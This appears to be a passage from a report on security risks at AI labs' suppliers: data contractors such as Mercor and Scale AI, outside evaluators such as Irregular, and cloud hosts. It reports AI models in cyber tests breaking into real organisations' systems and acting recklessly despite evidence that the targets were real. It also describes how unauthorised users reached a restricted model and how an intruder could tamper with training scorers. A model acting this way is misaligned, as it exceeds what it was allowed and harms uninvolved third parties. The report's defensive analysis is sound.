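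An investor can examine a startup and then decide not to invest. This seems more useful to a spy than owning shares, because a fund can examine several competing suppliers without investing in any. Many venture investors refuse to sign confidentiality agreements at an early stage, and a founder with four months of cash left is in a poor position to insist. Founders also tend to check whether a fund has money more carefully than where the money came from. The missing safeguard is to release information in stages and hold back customer names and technical details until the startup knows who is behind the offer.

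Minority shareholders have limited legal rights to information. Most American startups with venture funding are Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares. Larger investors usually negotiate for regular accounts, a yearly budget and the right to question managers. Some get a board observer, who attends meetings without voting. The model contracts of America's National Venture Capital Association let a company withhold trade secrets, so someone with 2% of the shares can't simply demand the source code. Informal access may be more useful, because a founder who hopes for a second investment will probably answer a friendly question about why the biggest customer delayed its order.

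The Information, a technology news site, reported, apparently in late 2023, that partners at the Chinese-linked investment firms Sequoia Capital China, Source Code Capital and ZhenFund had been travelling around the United States and quietly taking minority stakes in American AI startups. The site found about ten previously unreported deals. The startups included HeyGen and Opus Clip, which work on AI video and audio, and Generative Alpha, which was developing agents for financial research and also had money from the American firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ownership of these companies may have changed since the report.

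A fund seeking only a good return would have made the same trips and kept equally quiet, given the political tension, so none of this is evidence of spying. The concern is that Beijing could make a fund hand over what it learned. *Secure Innovation*, guidance from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, points out that Chinese law lets China's intelligence agencies compel organisations to cooperate, but this doesn't show that anyone has used that power on these investors. The Information was itself unsure what sensitive information a minority investor could obtain.

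### Keys left in public

Programs identify themselves to each other with keys and tokens, long strings of characters that work like passwords. A developer who is testing something may paste a key into a file and upload the file to GitHub, the most widely used site for storing code. Even if the developer later deletes the key, it remains in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps. Anyone who finds it there can often use it from anywhere, without a second login step, until someone cancels it.

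In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published *Exposure Report*, which describes a search for such mistakes at companies in the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent private AI firms. The search left out the few companies with no presence on GitHub. Wiz checked places that ordinary scanners tend to miss, such as old versions and deleted copies of projects, and logs. It also looked for employees' personal accounts, which it found through followers, code contributions and usernames that included a company's name, and for types of AI service key that many scanners don't recognise.

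Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it examined, or roughly thirty of them. The list includes firms as large as Anthropic, so the rate may not apply to a typical startup. The rate also counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as a company that leaked dozens of dangerous ones, and Wiz sells products that find such keys. In one serious case, at a company Wiz doesn't name, a token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys belonging to the company's employees also exposed the training data for many private models.

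Small companies leaked secrets too. Wiz found one at a firm with no public code projects and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation. It found none at a company with 60 public projects and 28 members, which suggests that good habits matter more than the amount of code. Automatic scanning before each upload would catch many of these mistakes, and keys that expire would limit the damage from the rest. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to tell companies about a leak either failed to reach them or got no reply, so startups also need somebody to read warnings.

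AI coding tools may be making the problem worse. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a report that counted 29 million leaked secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year. AI-assisted code leaked secrets at twice the usual rate. AI is also making defence cheaper. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant startup Town, said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile and now doesn't.

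Wiz's study found exposed keys but didn't identify anyone who stole them, so it isn't evidence of state involvement. State-linked hackers have used stolen or guessed credentials in other cases, however. According to Gerut's account of the FBI's findings, in 2025 North Korean hackers broke into the laptop of a developer at a supplier to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, stole the developer's credentials and took $1.46 billion from the exchange. CrowdStrike reports that Murky Panda, a group it links to China, tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American. Neither attack began with a key on GitHub, but a group that guesses passwords on this scale would presumably also use a key it found there.

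### Flattery, paid reports and conferences

An engineer who would never sell a password may still explain her work to someone who seems to admire it. The approach often starts with a message about a talk she gave or code she published. The sender asks her for a short paid report on a public subject, and later for one that draws on her own experience. Another approach is to invite her to speak at a foreign conference, where she can be questioned in person, away from her colleagues, and may leave her work laptop in her hotel room.

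China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, used this method on an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited him to give a talk and paid his expenses. There he met Xu Yanjun, a ministry officer using a false name. Xu later asked for technical details, and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. He arranged to meet Xu in Belgium in April 2018, where police arrested Xu. An American court later sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

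The case is strong evidence that a state cultivates engineers this way, but GE was a huge company with people who could work with the FBI. At a startup, the engineer who receives an odd message might herself be responsible for security, with nobody else to tell about it. She would probably also have broader access than any single engineer at GE, because a team of twelve can't easily limit each person to part of the system.

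Most evidence about how common such approaches are comes from officials. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. He didn't say how many of them worked at startups, and outsiders can't check the 20,000 figure.

North Korean hackers use a cruder version of this approach, and the evidence for it is firmer. They pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and Telegram and send candidates a coding test that contains malware. Gerut reports that in late 2025 one group targeted at least 21 cryptocurrency and financial technology firms in two months and used AI to fake video calls with real executives. According to Otto, the United States and its allies warned in September 2026 about North Korean hackers posing as employers, including AI firms. The aim was again largely to steal cryptocurrency, but a candidate who runs the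 test on a work laptop gives the attacker access to whatever that laptop can open.

### One engineer at a twelve-person startup

The invented startup making a simulated chip-design program for Heron, the frontier lab's next model, has twelve employees. One of them, Maya, looks after its servers. A recruiter offers her a job at a better-known AI company and sends a coding test, which she runs on her work laptop. The test works normally, but a program hidden in it copies her saved passwords and the tokens that keep her logged in.

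| What Maya's laptop opens | What the intruder finds there |
|---|---|
| Code storage | The practice tasks and the software that scores them |
| Cloud account, as administrator | Fault reports from the lab, with samples of Heron's failed attempts |
| Chat channel shared with the lab | Names of lab staff, deadlines, complaints about what the model does badly |
| Company documents | Contracts with this lab and two of its competitors |
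| Release key | The power to publish an update that the lab will download |

The intruder gets a good description of what the lab is trying to teach Heron and evidence of how far it has got. He doesn't get the model's weights, which never left the lab and its cloud partner. The two other contracts let him compare the lab's orders with its competitors' orders. He can also use Maya's account to write to the lab's engineers in a conversation they already trust.

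With the release key, the intruder could also change the scoring software so that it gives full marks to chip designs with a certain flaw, which Heron would then learn to produce. He could also hide malware in the update to try to reach the lab's own systems. A careful lab would run the program on isolated machines and inspect updates first, so either attempt might fail, but the intruder would still have the documents.

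Maya has so much access because everyone at the company does. Suppose each employee has a 3% chance a year of falling for something like the coding test. If any of the twelve employees can open everything, the chance that an intruder gets it all is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31% a year. If only two people can, the chance is about 6%.

Companies differ widely in how much internal data they leave open to employees. Material Security examined four companies where a suspected North Korean had recently reached onboarding. One shared its roughly 15 million source-code files with almost nobody beyond their owners, Zorz reports. At another, 68% of the files containing Social Security numbers were open to every account in the company or to anyone with a link, so a new employee could have read them immediately.

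## What have breaches at data contractors exposed?

A data contractor can't keep outsiders away from its customers' work because it relies on them to do it. It gives thousands of people instructions, a login and a look at a lab's model. The best-documented breach at such a company, at Mercor in San Francisco in spring 2026, apparently started with a compromised piece of free software rather than with one of these workers. It may have exposed material from several competing labs at once.

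### How a data contractor works

Suppose the lab that develops Heron wants the model to read chest X-rays better. The lab needs 200 radiologists for six weeks to write hard cases and grade the model's answers, and may not need them again for a year. A data contractor finds the radiologists, pays them, checks their work and delivers the results.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts, though far fewer can be working at any one time. In October 2025 Mercor counted over 30,000 on its projects. They earned more than $85 an hour on average and over $1.5 million a day in total. Dividing the daily total by the hourly rate gives about 17,600 hours of work a day, or 35 minutes per person, so most of them must have worked in short bursts or had another job.

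Joining is quick. An applicant uploads a CV and spends about 20 minutes on video with an AI interviewer. If she suits a project, she agrees to keep it confidential and receives a guide that explains what the customer considers a good answer, with examples of good and bad ones. She also sees the rubric and the answers she has to grade, which may come from an unreleased model.

A data contractor has good reason to serve several labs at once. Finding and testing an expert such as a radiologist costs money, every lab can use her, and a contractor with only one customer would have no work for her whenever that customer changed its plans. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, and Meta was another until the breach. The Information found in a Mercor financial document that developers of foundation models, the large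 general-purpose models on which other products run, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its individual contractors.

Experience also passes from one customer's project to the next. Foody writes of Mercor's work for labs and for other businesses: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A manager who has seen which kind of rubric works for one lab will probably write a similar one for the next, even without showing anyone the first lab's documents.

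Mercor is also collecting more kinds of material. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). An intruder might now find both a lab's rubrics and its practice environments at one supplier, instead of having to break into two.

### Forty minutes in March

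The attack began on 19 March 2026, when a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free scanner that programmers use to check their software for security flaws. The group used Trivy to steal credentials from projects that ran it, including LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to many companies' AI models.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers think the attackers next took over the PyPI account of a maintainer, someone trusted to publish new versions. PyPI is the public site from which Python programmers download libraries. The developers believe the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly there on 24 March, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process. This didn't require altering the library's public source code, so someone reading that code would have seen nothing wrong.

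The two malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and login tokens, and sent whatever they found to the attackers. One of them ran every time Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

Forty minutes is long enough to do a lot of damage when automated systems do much of the downloading. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, or about 2,200 times a minute. That average rate would produce about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The number of victims would be far lower, because one company's systems may download the same library many times a day, and a project that specifies an older version doesn't pick up the new one. LiteLLM's own packaged server specified its versions this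 way, so the customers running it were unaffected.

It is less certain how the intruders got from a stolen password to Mercor's files. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, cites reports that they entered with a stolen credential for Tailscale, which gives remote staff a private connection to a company's network. He also describes other TeamPCP break-ins that Wiz investigated. In those, the group tested stolen keys with an automatic tool and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, so a company that took a week to replace its passwords would have been too late.

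On 30 March, the extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken Mercor's data, and Mercor confirmed a breach the next day. Security researchers believe that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, but it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor confirmed much less than the hackers claimed:

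| Subject | Mercor's public statements | The hackers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | It was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM | Lapsus$ broke in and took data |
| Total amount | No figure | About four terabytes |
| Code and records | No confirmation of theft | 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database |
| Workers' files | No confirmation of theft | About three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |

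According to TechInformed, Mercor's spokesperson declined to tell TechCrunch whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data. The gang published samples, which Nolan, citing TechCrunch, describes as apparent Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some real data, but they don't confirm how much it took. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's finding but attributes its breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes".

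The amount of data the hackers claim to have is a poor guide to what the labs lost. If the breakdown is right, almost three-quarters of it consists of interviews and identity documents. The labs' secrets would take up very little space, since 20,000 rubrics at 50 kilobytes each fit in one gigabyte. The hackers could therefore have every rubric Mercor held or hardly any, whether the total is accurate or exaggerated tenfold.

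The workers' files could help a North Korean job applicant, who needs a real person's name and documents. A recorded interview also provides a face and a voice to imitate. Within days of the breach, TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, pointed out the risk of deepfakes. An intelligence service could also use the files to find people who train a particular lab's models. The files could stay useful for years, since a passport can be valid for ten years and people can't change their faces.

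### What customers and workers did

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, an extract from the newspaper). The Next Web reports that OpenAI opened an inquiry but kept its current projects going. The evidence for an inquiry at Anthropic is weaker. The Next Web mentions one in its summary, but the article says Anthropic had made no public comment. Anthropic also declined to comment to the Journal.

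Workers filed the first class action in California on 1 April, alleging that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven such suits. Some also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared what it collected with customers. The breach allegedly exposed screenshots of those computers, which could show a lab's task as well as a worker's private messages. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor told the Journal it "strongly dispute[s]" what it called speculative claims.

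These suits concern personal data, so they may never establish which training secrets leaked. A lab has reason not to sue, since it would have to describe in some detail what it had lost.

Meta's pause was still in force in July, according to 茄子, but Mercor kept growing. Riley reports that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Mercor might have grown faster with Meta's business, and most of its revenue goes to contractors. Still, its investors don't seem to have lost much from the breach, which fits the earlier argument that suppliers bear only part of the harm.

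### Would the data help a competitor?

Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, called the leak "a major national security issue". He said it had made leading training data from every major lab available to China, and he put the data's value in the billions. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor. Both could be right, because a Chinese company could get the data without being able to make much use of it.

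Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Tan's view some support. The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising exclusivity. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could get what might be months of expert work for less than one day's wages. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to look for such data, citing Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained their own models on large numbers of Claude's answers. If true, that shows a willingness to take shortcuts, but sending questions to a competitor's model is quite different from buying stolen files.

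However, Kannegieter also says that outsiders don't know how much of the leak was training data or secret methods, and how much was information about the experts. Tan's estimate depends on that split. The price doesn't show what the split was, because thieves tend to sell cheaply. They can't easily prove that the files are good, they can sell the same files again, and the buyer takes a legal risk.

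Some of the material would also be much more useful than the rest. A finished set of questions, expert answers and rubrics could help almost any developer that has a model and the chips to train it. A guide to correcting one model's faults would be less useful to a developer whose model has different faults, though it might still reveal what a competitor was working on.

Chinese developers can also get similar data legally. Kannegieter names Datatang and Dataocean AI among the Chinese companies that prepare specialised datasets. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor wants to open an office in Asia and win Chinese AI developers as customers. Those developers would be hiring a company that gained its expertise by working for American labs, though they would not be buying the labs'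 files. These legal options make the stolen data somewhat less valuable to Chinese developers, but they are also a concern that better computer security won't address.

None of these accounts identifies a state or Chinese lab that obtained or used the data. Kannegieter makes a prediction but names no buyer, and TeamPCP and Lapsus$ appear to be criminals looking for money. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a buyer would keep quiet and a model trained on stolen rubrics would look much like one trained on similar rubrics from elsewhere.

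According to the security company Halborn (2026), unauthorised users learned from the stolen data how Anthropic names its tools, and worked out from this how to reach Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. Halborn doesn't link these users to a state. If this account is right, they were helped by information that few people would have thought to protect.

On this evidence, Tan was right to treat the possible loss as a national security matter, but his estimate of billions is a guess, because nobody has publicly established what the files contained. The evidence also doesn't establish that China received the data.

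### Scale AI's open documents

A year earlier, in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. The reporters found 85 such documents, with thousands of pages. At least seven were manuals, marked confidential by Google, that described the weaknesses of its chatbot Bard and how to correct them. Other files held 700 conversation prompts for an xAI project, and examples of good and bad speech for Meta.

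Some spreadsheets listed workers' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, so a malicious visitor could have changed the instructions and caused workers to train the model to do the wrong thing. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped its users from sharing documents publicly. Business Insider found no sign that the open files had led to a breach, but an outsider who copied a public document would leave little evidence.

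Scale's code names did little to hide its customers. Contractors told the reporters that they often recognised the customer from the task, and that some of them asked the chatbot which company had made it. One presentation also carried Google's logo.

In the same month, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Google and OpenAI moved to reduce their work with Scale, and a likely reason is that a competitor now owned nearly half of a company that knew their plans. The sale of a contractor's shares could therefore expose a lab's plans to a competitor without any theft.

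A contractor's confidential documents could also leave with an employee. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired, accusing them of misappropriating trade secrets. Scale alleged that before leaving, Ling had copied more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and strategy to a personal Google Drive and had promoted Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said Mercor had never looked at the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them. Ling denied using them. The suit is about competition between two American companies, but a foreign intelligence service would also be interested in documents on what Scale's customers want.

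### Why it is hard to vet the workers

A stranger can also buy a contractor's login. Business Insider reported that people were advertising accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform for such work, for sale or rent in Facebook groups. In 2025, Inc. magazine described internal Scale documents about a project for Google in which people submitted worthless answers and some hid their location to get around country restrictions. Scale disputed the article and said it removed such work before delivery. The people in these cases probably wanted money, since a login that pays American wages is worth a lot in a poorer country, but a spy could rent one too.

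Screening produces many false alarms even when everyone uses their own account. Suppose a contractor takes on 40,000 people in a year, ten of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. A check that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the honest applicants would flag about 809 people. Reviewing each for two hours would take about 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A company of Mercor's size could easily pay for that, but the time each check takes is still the harder problem when a customer wants 200 radiologists by Monday.

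Stricter identity checks can also make a breach worse. To confirm that the person working is the one it hired, a contractor may ask for a passport, a video and regular photographs, much the same material the hackers say they took from Mercor. A contractor can limit the damage by deleting the passport scan after the check and keeping only the result. It could also give newcomers less sensitive work until they have a track record, though a patient spy could do good work for a month to gain access to more sensitive work.

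### What dividing the work protects

Contractors already divide their work among many people, which gives some protection. If a project has 100,000 tasks and each worker does 200, a dishonest worker sees only 0.2% of them. Someone who wanted the whole dataset would have to recruit hundreds of workers or break into the company.

The guide and the rubric are different because everyone on the project needs them. If 800 people receive the same guide and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. With 20 people, it would be about 2%. A lab could give each small group only the part of the rubric it needs, but graders working from different instructions will be less consistent, and consistent grading is a large part of what the lab is paying for.

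Dividing tasks among workers doesn't protect against someone inside the contractor's own systems, which hold all the pieces. If their claims are true, the Mercor hackers didn't need to recruit any workers, such as radiologists, to get the data. If a contractor stored each customer's data separately, with separate keys, an intruder would at least have to break in again to reach another lab's projects.

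## How exposed are outside evaluators and cloud partners?

Data contractors learn what a lab wants its next model to do, while outside evaluators learn how well the model does it, often before its release, and cloud partners store the model itself. In 2026 the evaluator Irregular and several small hosting companies had security failures that they didn't notice for weeks or months. The failures at Irregular were accidents, while the known thefts at the hosting companies appear to be by criminals. The largest cloud companies may be better defended than the labs they serve.

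### What an evaluator gets

A month before Heron's release, its lab asks an outside firm to test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. The firm gets a login to the unreleased model. Labs often switch off some safeguards for these tests, such as classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Otherwise, the model might fail a test only because a safeguard blocked it. The evaluator may therefore have access to a more dangerous version of Heron than any customer will get.

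The firm builds a practice network, has the model work on it for hours at a time and keeps a transcript of each attempt. Someone who stole the firm's login could use a model without safeguards until the lab cancelled the login. The transcripts show how Heron plans a long task, and a competitor could train its own model to imitate them. The firm's report lists the tasks Heron fails and the safeguards that fail, and this information stays useful until the lab fixes the faults. A foreign developer could even use the scores to work out how far behind it is.

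None of this includes the weights. But a lab can cancel a login in a minute, and it can't recall a copied report.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv startup. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) describes it as three years old, with $80 million in funding and a $450 million valuation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used it, and Irregular's website also listed Google, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

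The trouble arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and some of them broke into the systems of real organisations.

| Lab | When it happened | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three cases | From April 2026 | 23–24 July, in its own review | 30 July |
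| Anthropic, a fourth case | January 2026 | August, in its own review | September |
| OpenAI | May | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | May | Late July, from Irregular | 6 August |
| Google | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September |

The May dates come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that Irregular confirmed all four labs' cases were part of the same issue. Constantin dates the Anthropic cases to May too, but Anthropic gives earlier dates.

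Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Without the incident at Hugging Face, the connection might have stayed open longer.

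The first search also missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic had the transcript all along, but the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which turned up nothing else as serious.

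By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and they hadn't noticed the activity either. In the most serious of those cases, the model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) writes that one of its models exploited a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target's, and that Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's own data. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google's model got into three companies but apparently retrieved no information. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed a break-in by its model but not a press report that the model had altered the victim's internal systems.

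### Who was at fault?

Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that no open issues remained. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". His criticism is quite compatible with Irregular's defence, since a simple mistake is easier to excuse as an accident even though failing to guard against it is harder to excuse.

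Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that either could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. In July it also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It partly withdrew this in September because a closer study showed that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and acted recklessly. Anthropic still believes that nothing would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

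These were accidents, and no account suggests that a foreign state arranged the open connection, knew about it or used it. They still show how long a fault can last at a supplier that four rich and security-conscious customers had chosen. An intruder in the test environment could perhaps have sent transcripts out through the same connection, and it isn't clear that anyone would have noticed.

Security monitoring helped the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, catch unauthorised activity by models it was testing. According to OpenAI, the institute started a test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and another lab took 19 actions that the institute hadn't authorised. On 28 July its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. Detection took three days from the start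 of the test, compared with two to seven months at Irregular. The institute was watching the traffic while its tests ran, but the two cases differ in other ways, and large transfers are easier to spot than a few stolen passwords.

### One evaluator for four labs

The Next Web argues that the concentration is the real risk: a small company sits between the major labs and the question of how dangerous their models are. (The article also blames Irregular for the Hugging Face breach, which is wrong. ComplexDiscovery points out that the breach began in OpenAI's own test environment.)

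The argument is only partly right. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. If four labs each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one lab is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, but the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000. If they share an evaluator, both chances are 5%. The average number of labs affected per year is 0.2 either way. Sharing makes breaches rarer but bigger. It may also reduce the evaluator's own chance of a breach below 5%, because one evaluator with four large customers can afford a better security team than four evaluators with one each.

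Sharing an evaluator looks riskier when attackers can choose their targets. A state-linked actor who breaks into an evaluator shared by four labs gets all their test results in one operation, which justifies a much bigger effort. The results are also more valuable together, because they come from similar tests and the attacker can compare them to see which lab is ahead at what.

Labs have responded by tightening their requirements. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. Anthropic has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. This is probably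 a good way to find out what went wrong, but it also gives a second evaluator more of the lab's secrets to protect.

ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts between Irregular and the labs aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how they divided the responsibility. Google had known about the incidents since the end of July, but according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it didn't think they required public disclosure. An evaluator's other customers may need to know about such incidents to decide whether to keep sending it models.

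### The guests in Mythos Preview

In April 2026 some people used a restricted model without permission. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them already had access to other Anthropic models through work for a contractor. The group used this access and guessed where the new model was from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

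Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. According to Bloomberg's source, the group involved wanted to play with new models rather than do harm, and avoided cybersecurity tasks. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the models' weights.

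If Halborn is right that the naming pattern came from the Mercor breach, the group combined information from one supplier with a login from another. The contractor's worker was an insider whom Anthropic's vetting of its own staff would not have caught. The group also talked to a journalist, which a spy would not do. Anthropic's reference to a "report" suggests that the company learned of the access from outside, so a quieter user might have kept access for longer than two weeks.

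### Who can touch the weights on rented machines?

Outside evaluators normally see only a model's answers, while a cloud partner stores its weights. Suppose Heron runs in a rented data centre. The lab's own cloud administrators can reach the weights, and the partner's administrators might too, because they control the software underneath every customer's machines. Technicians can open the server cabinets, and support engineers may get temporary access when something breaks. A flaw in the software that separates customers can also expose the weights to another customer on the same hardware.

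Different protections deal with different people on this list:

| Protection | Whom it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored files | A thief with a stolen disk or a copied file | Anyone who can also get the key |
| Encryption of network traffic | Someone tapping the cable between machines | The machines at both ends |
| Restricted administration | A single cloud employee acting alone | Several employees together, or a flaw in the administration software |
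| Confidential computing | Administrators and other customers trying to read memory | Flaws in the chip, some physical attacks, stolen logins |

A chip can't compute on data protected by ordinary encryption, so the machine has to decrypt Heron's weights before it can run the model. An administrator with enough control could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside itself. When the machine starts, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The lab's key server releases the key to the weights only if the signature and the measurement are both correct. If an administrator has added a program that copies memory, the measurement changes and the server withholds the key.

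Confidential computing is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the signing keys. They could then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including for Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs (the chips that run most AI models). Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, so a lab that relies on confidential computing still depends on the physical security of the building that houses the servers.

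None of these measures helps if an intruder has the lab's own administrator login. To the cloud, he looks like the customer.

### Large clouds and GPU-rental firms

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have run clouds for well over a decade. Newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda mainly rent out GPUs, and some have become important to frontier labs. OpenAI, for example, has contracts with CoreWeave worth more than $20 billion.

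Independent assessments allow only a rough comparison of these companies, because none has applied the same security test to all of them. Amazon paid the British security consultancy NCC Group to examine Nitro, the specialized chips and software that run its cloud machines. In 2023 NCC Group reported that it had found no gaps in Amazon's claim that its employees have no way to log in to these machines or read customers' memory. NCC Group reviewed the design, so customers still have to trust that Amazon built what it described. Few of the smaller firms have published anything comparable.

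The research firm SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds in a ranking called ClusterMAX, with security as one of several criteria. The first edition, in March 2025, put CoreWeave alone in the top class, above all the large clouds. Newer providers therefore aren't necessarily worse, but the rating also counts speed, price and support, so a high place doesn't prove that a provider is secure. The bottom class included firms that lacked even SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the routine audits that many business customers demand. GPU-rental firms vary very widely, and the cheapest offers may come from the least secure ones.

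Cloud providers also share weaknesses. In 2024 and again in 2025, Wiz found serious flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many clouds use to give customers' programs access to GPUs. A malicious program could escape its container, the software wrapper meant to isolate it, and take over the machine it was running on. Wiz advised clouds not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine adds a second barrier, but a firm trying to get the most out of every GPU may be tempted to skip it.

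A lab that uses several cloud partners should worry most about the least secure one that holds a copy of the weights. In a hypothetical case where three partners have yearly theft risks of 0.5%, 0.5% and 3%, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4%, and the third partner accounts for three-quarters of that risk. Moving its copy to one of the more secure partners would reduce the total risk more than any security improvement at the other two.

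### Two million prompts with bait

Many small companies send their prompts to a host that runs the model for them, rather than renting machines. The prompts often go through a router, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. Customers can rarely see who reads the text on the way. The security company Dragos found a way to check, which its chief research officer describes in a blog post (Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

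Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique bait, such as a web link or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of the bait meant that somebody had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could connect each use to the model, the router and the privacy setting. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes that requests took, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

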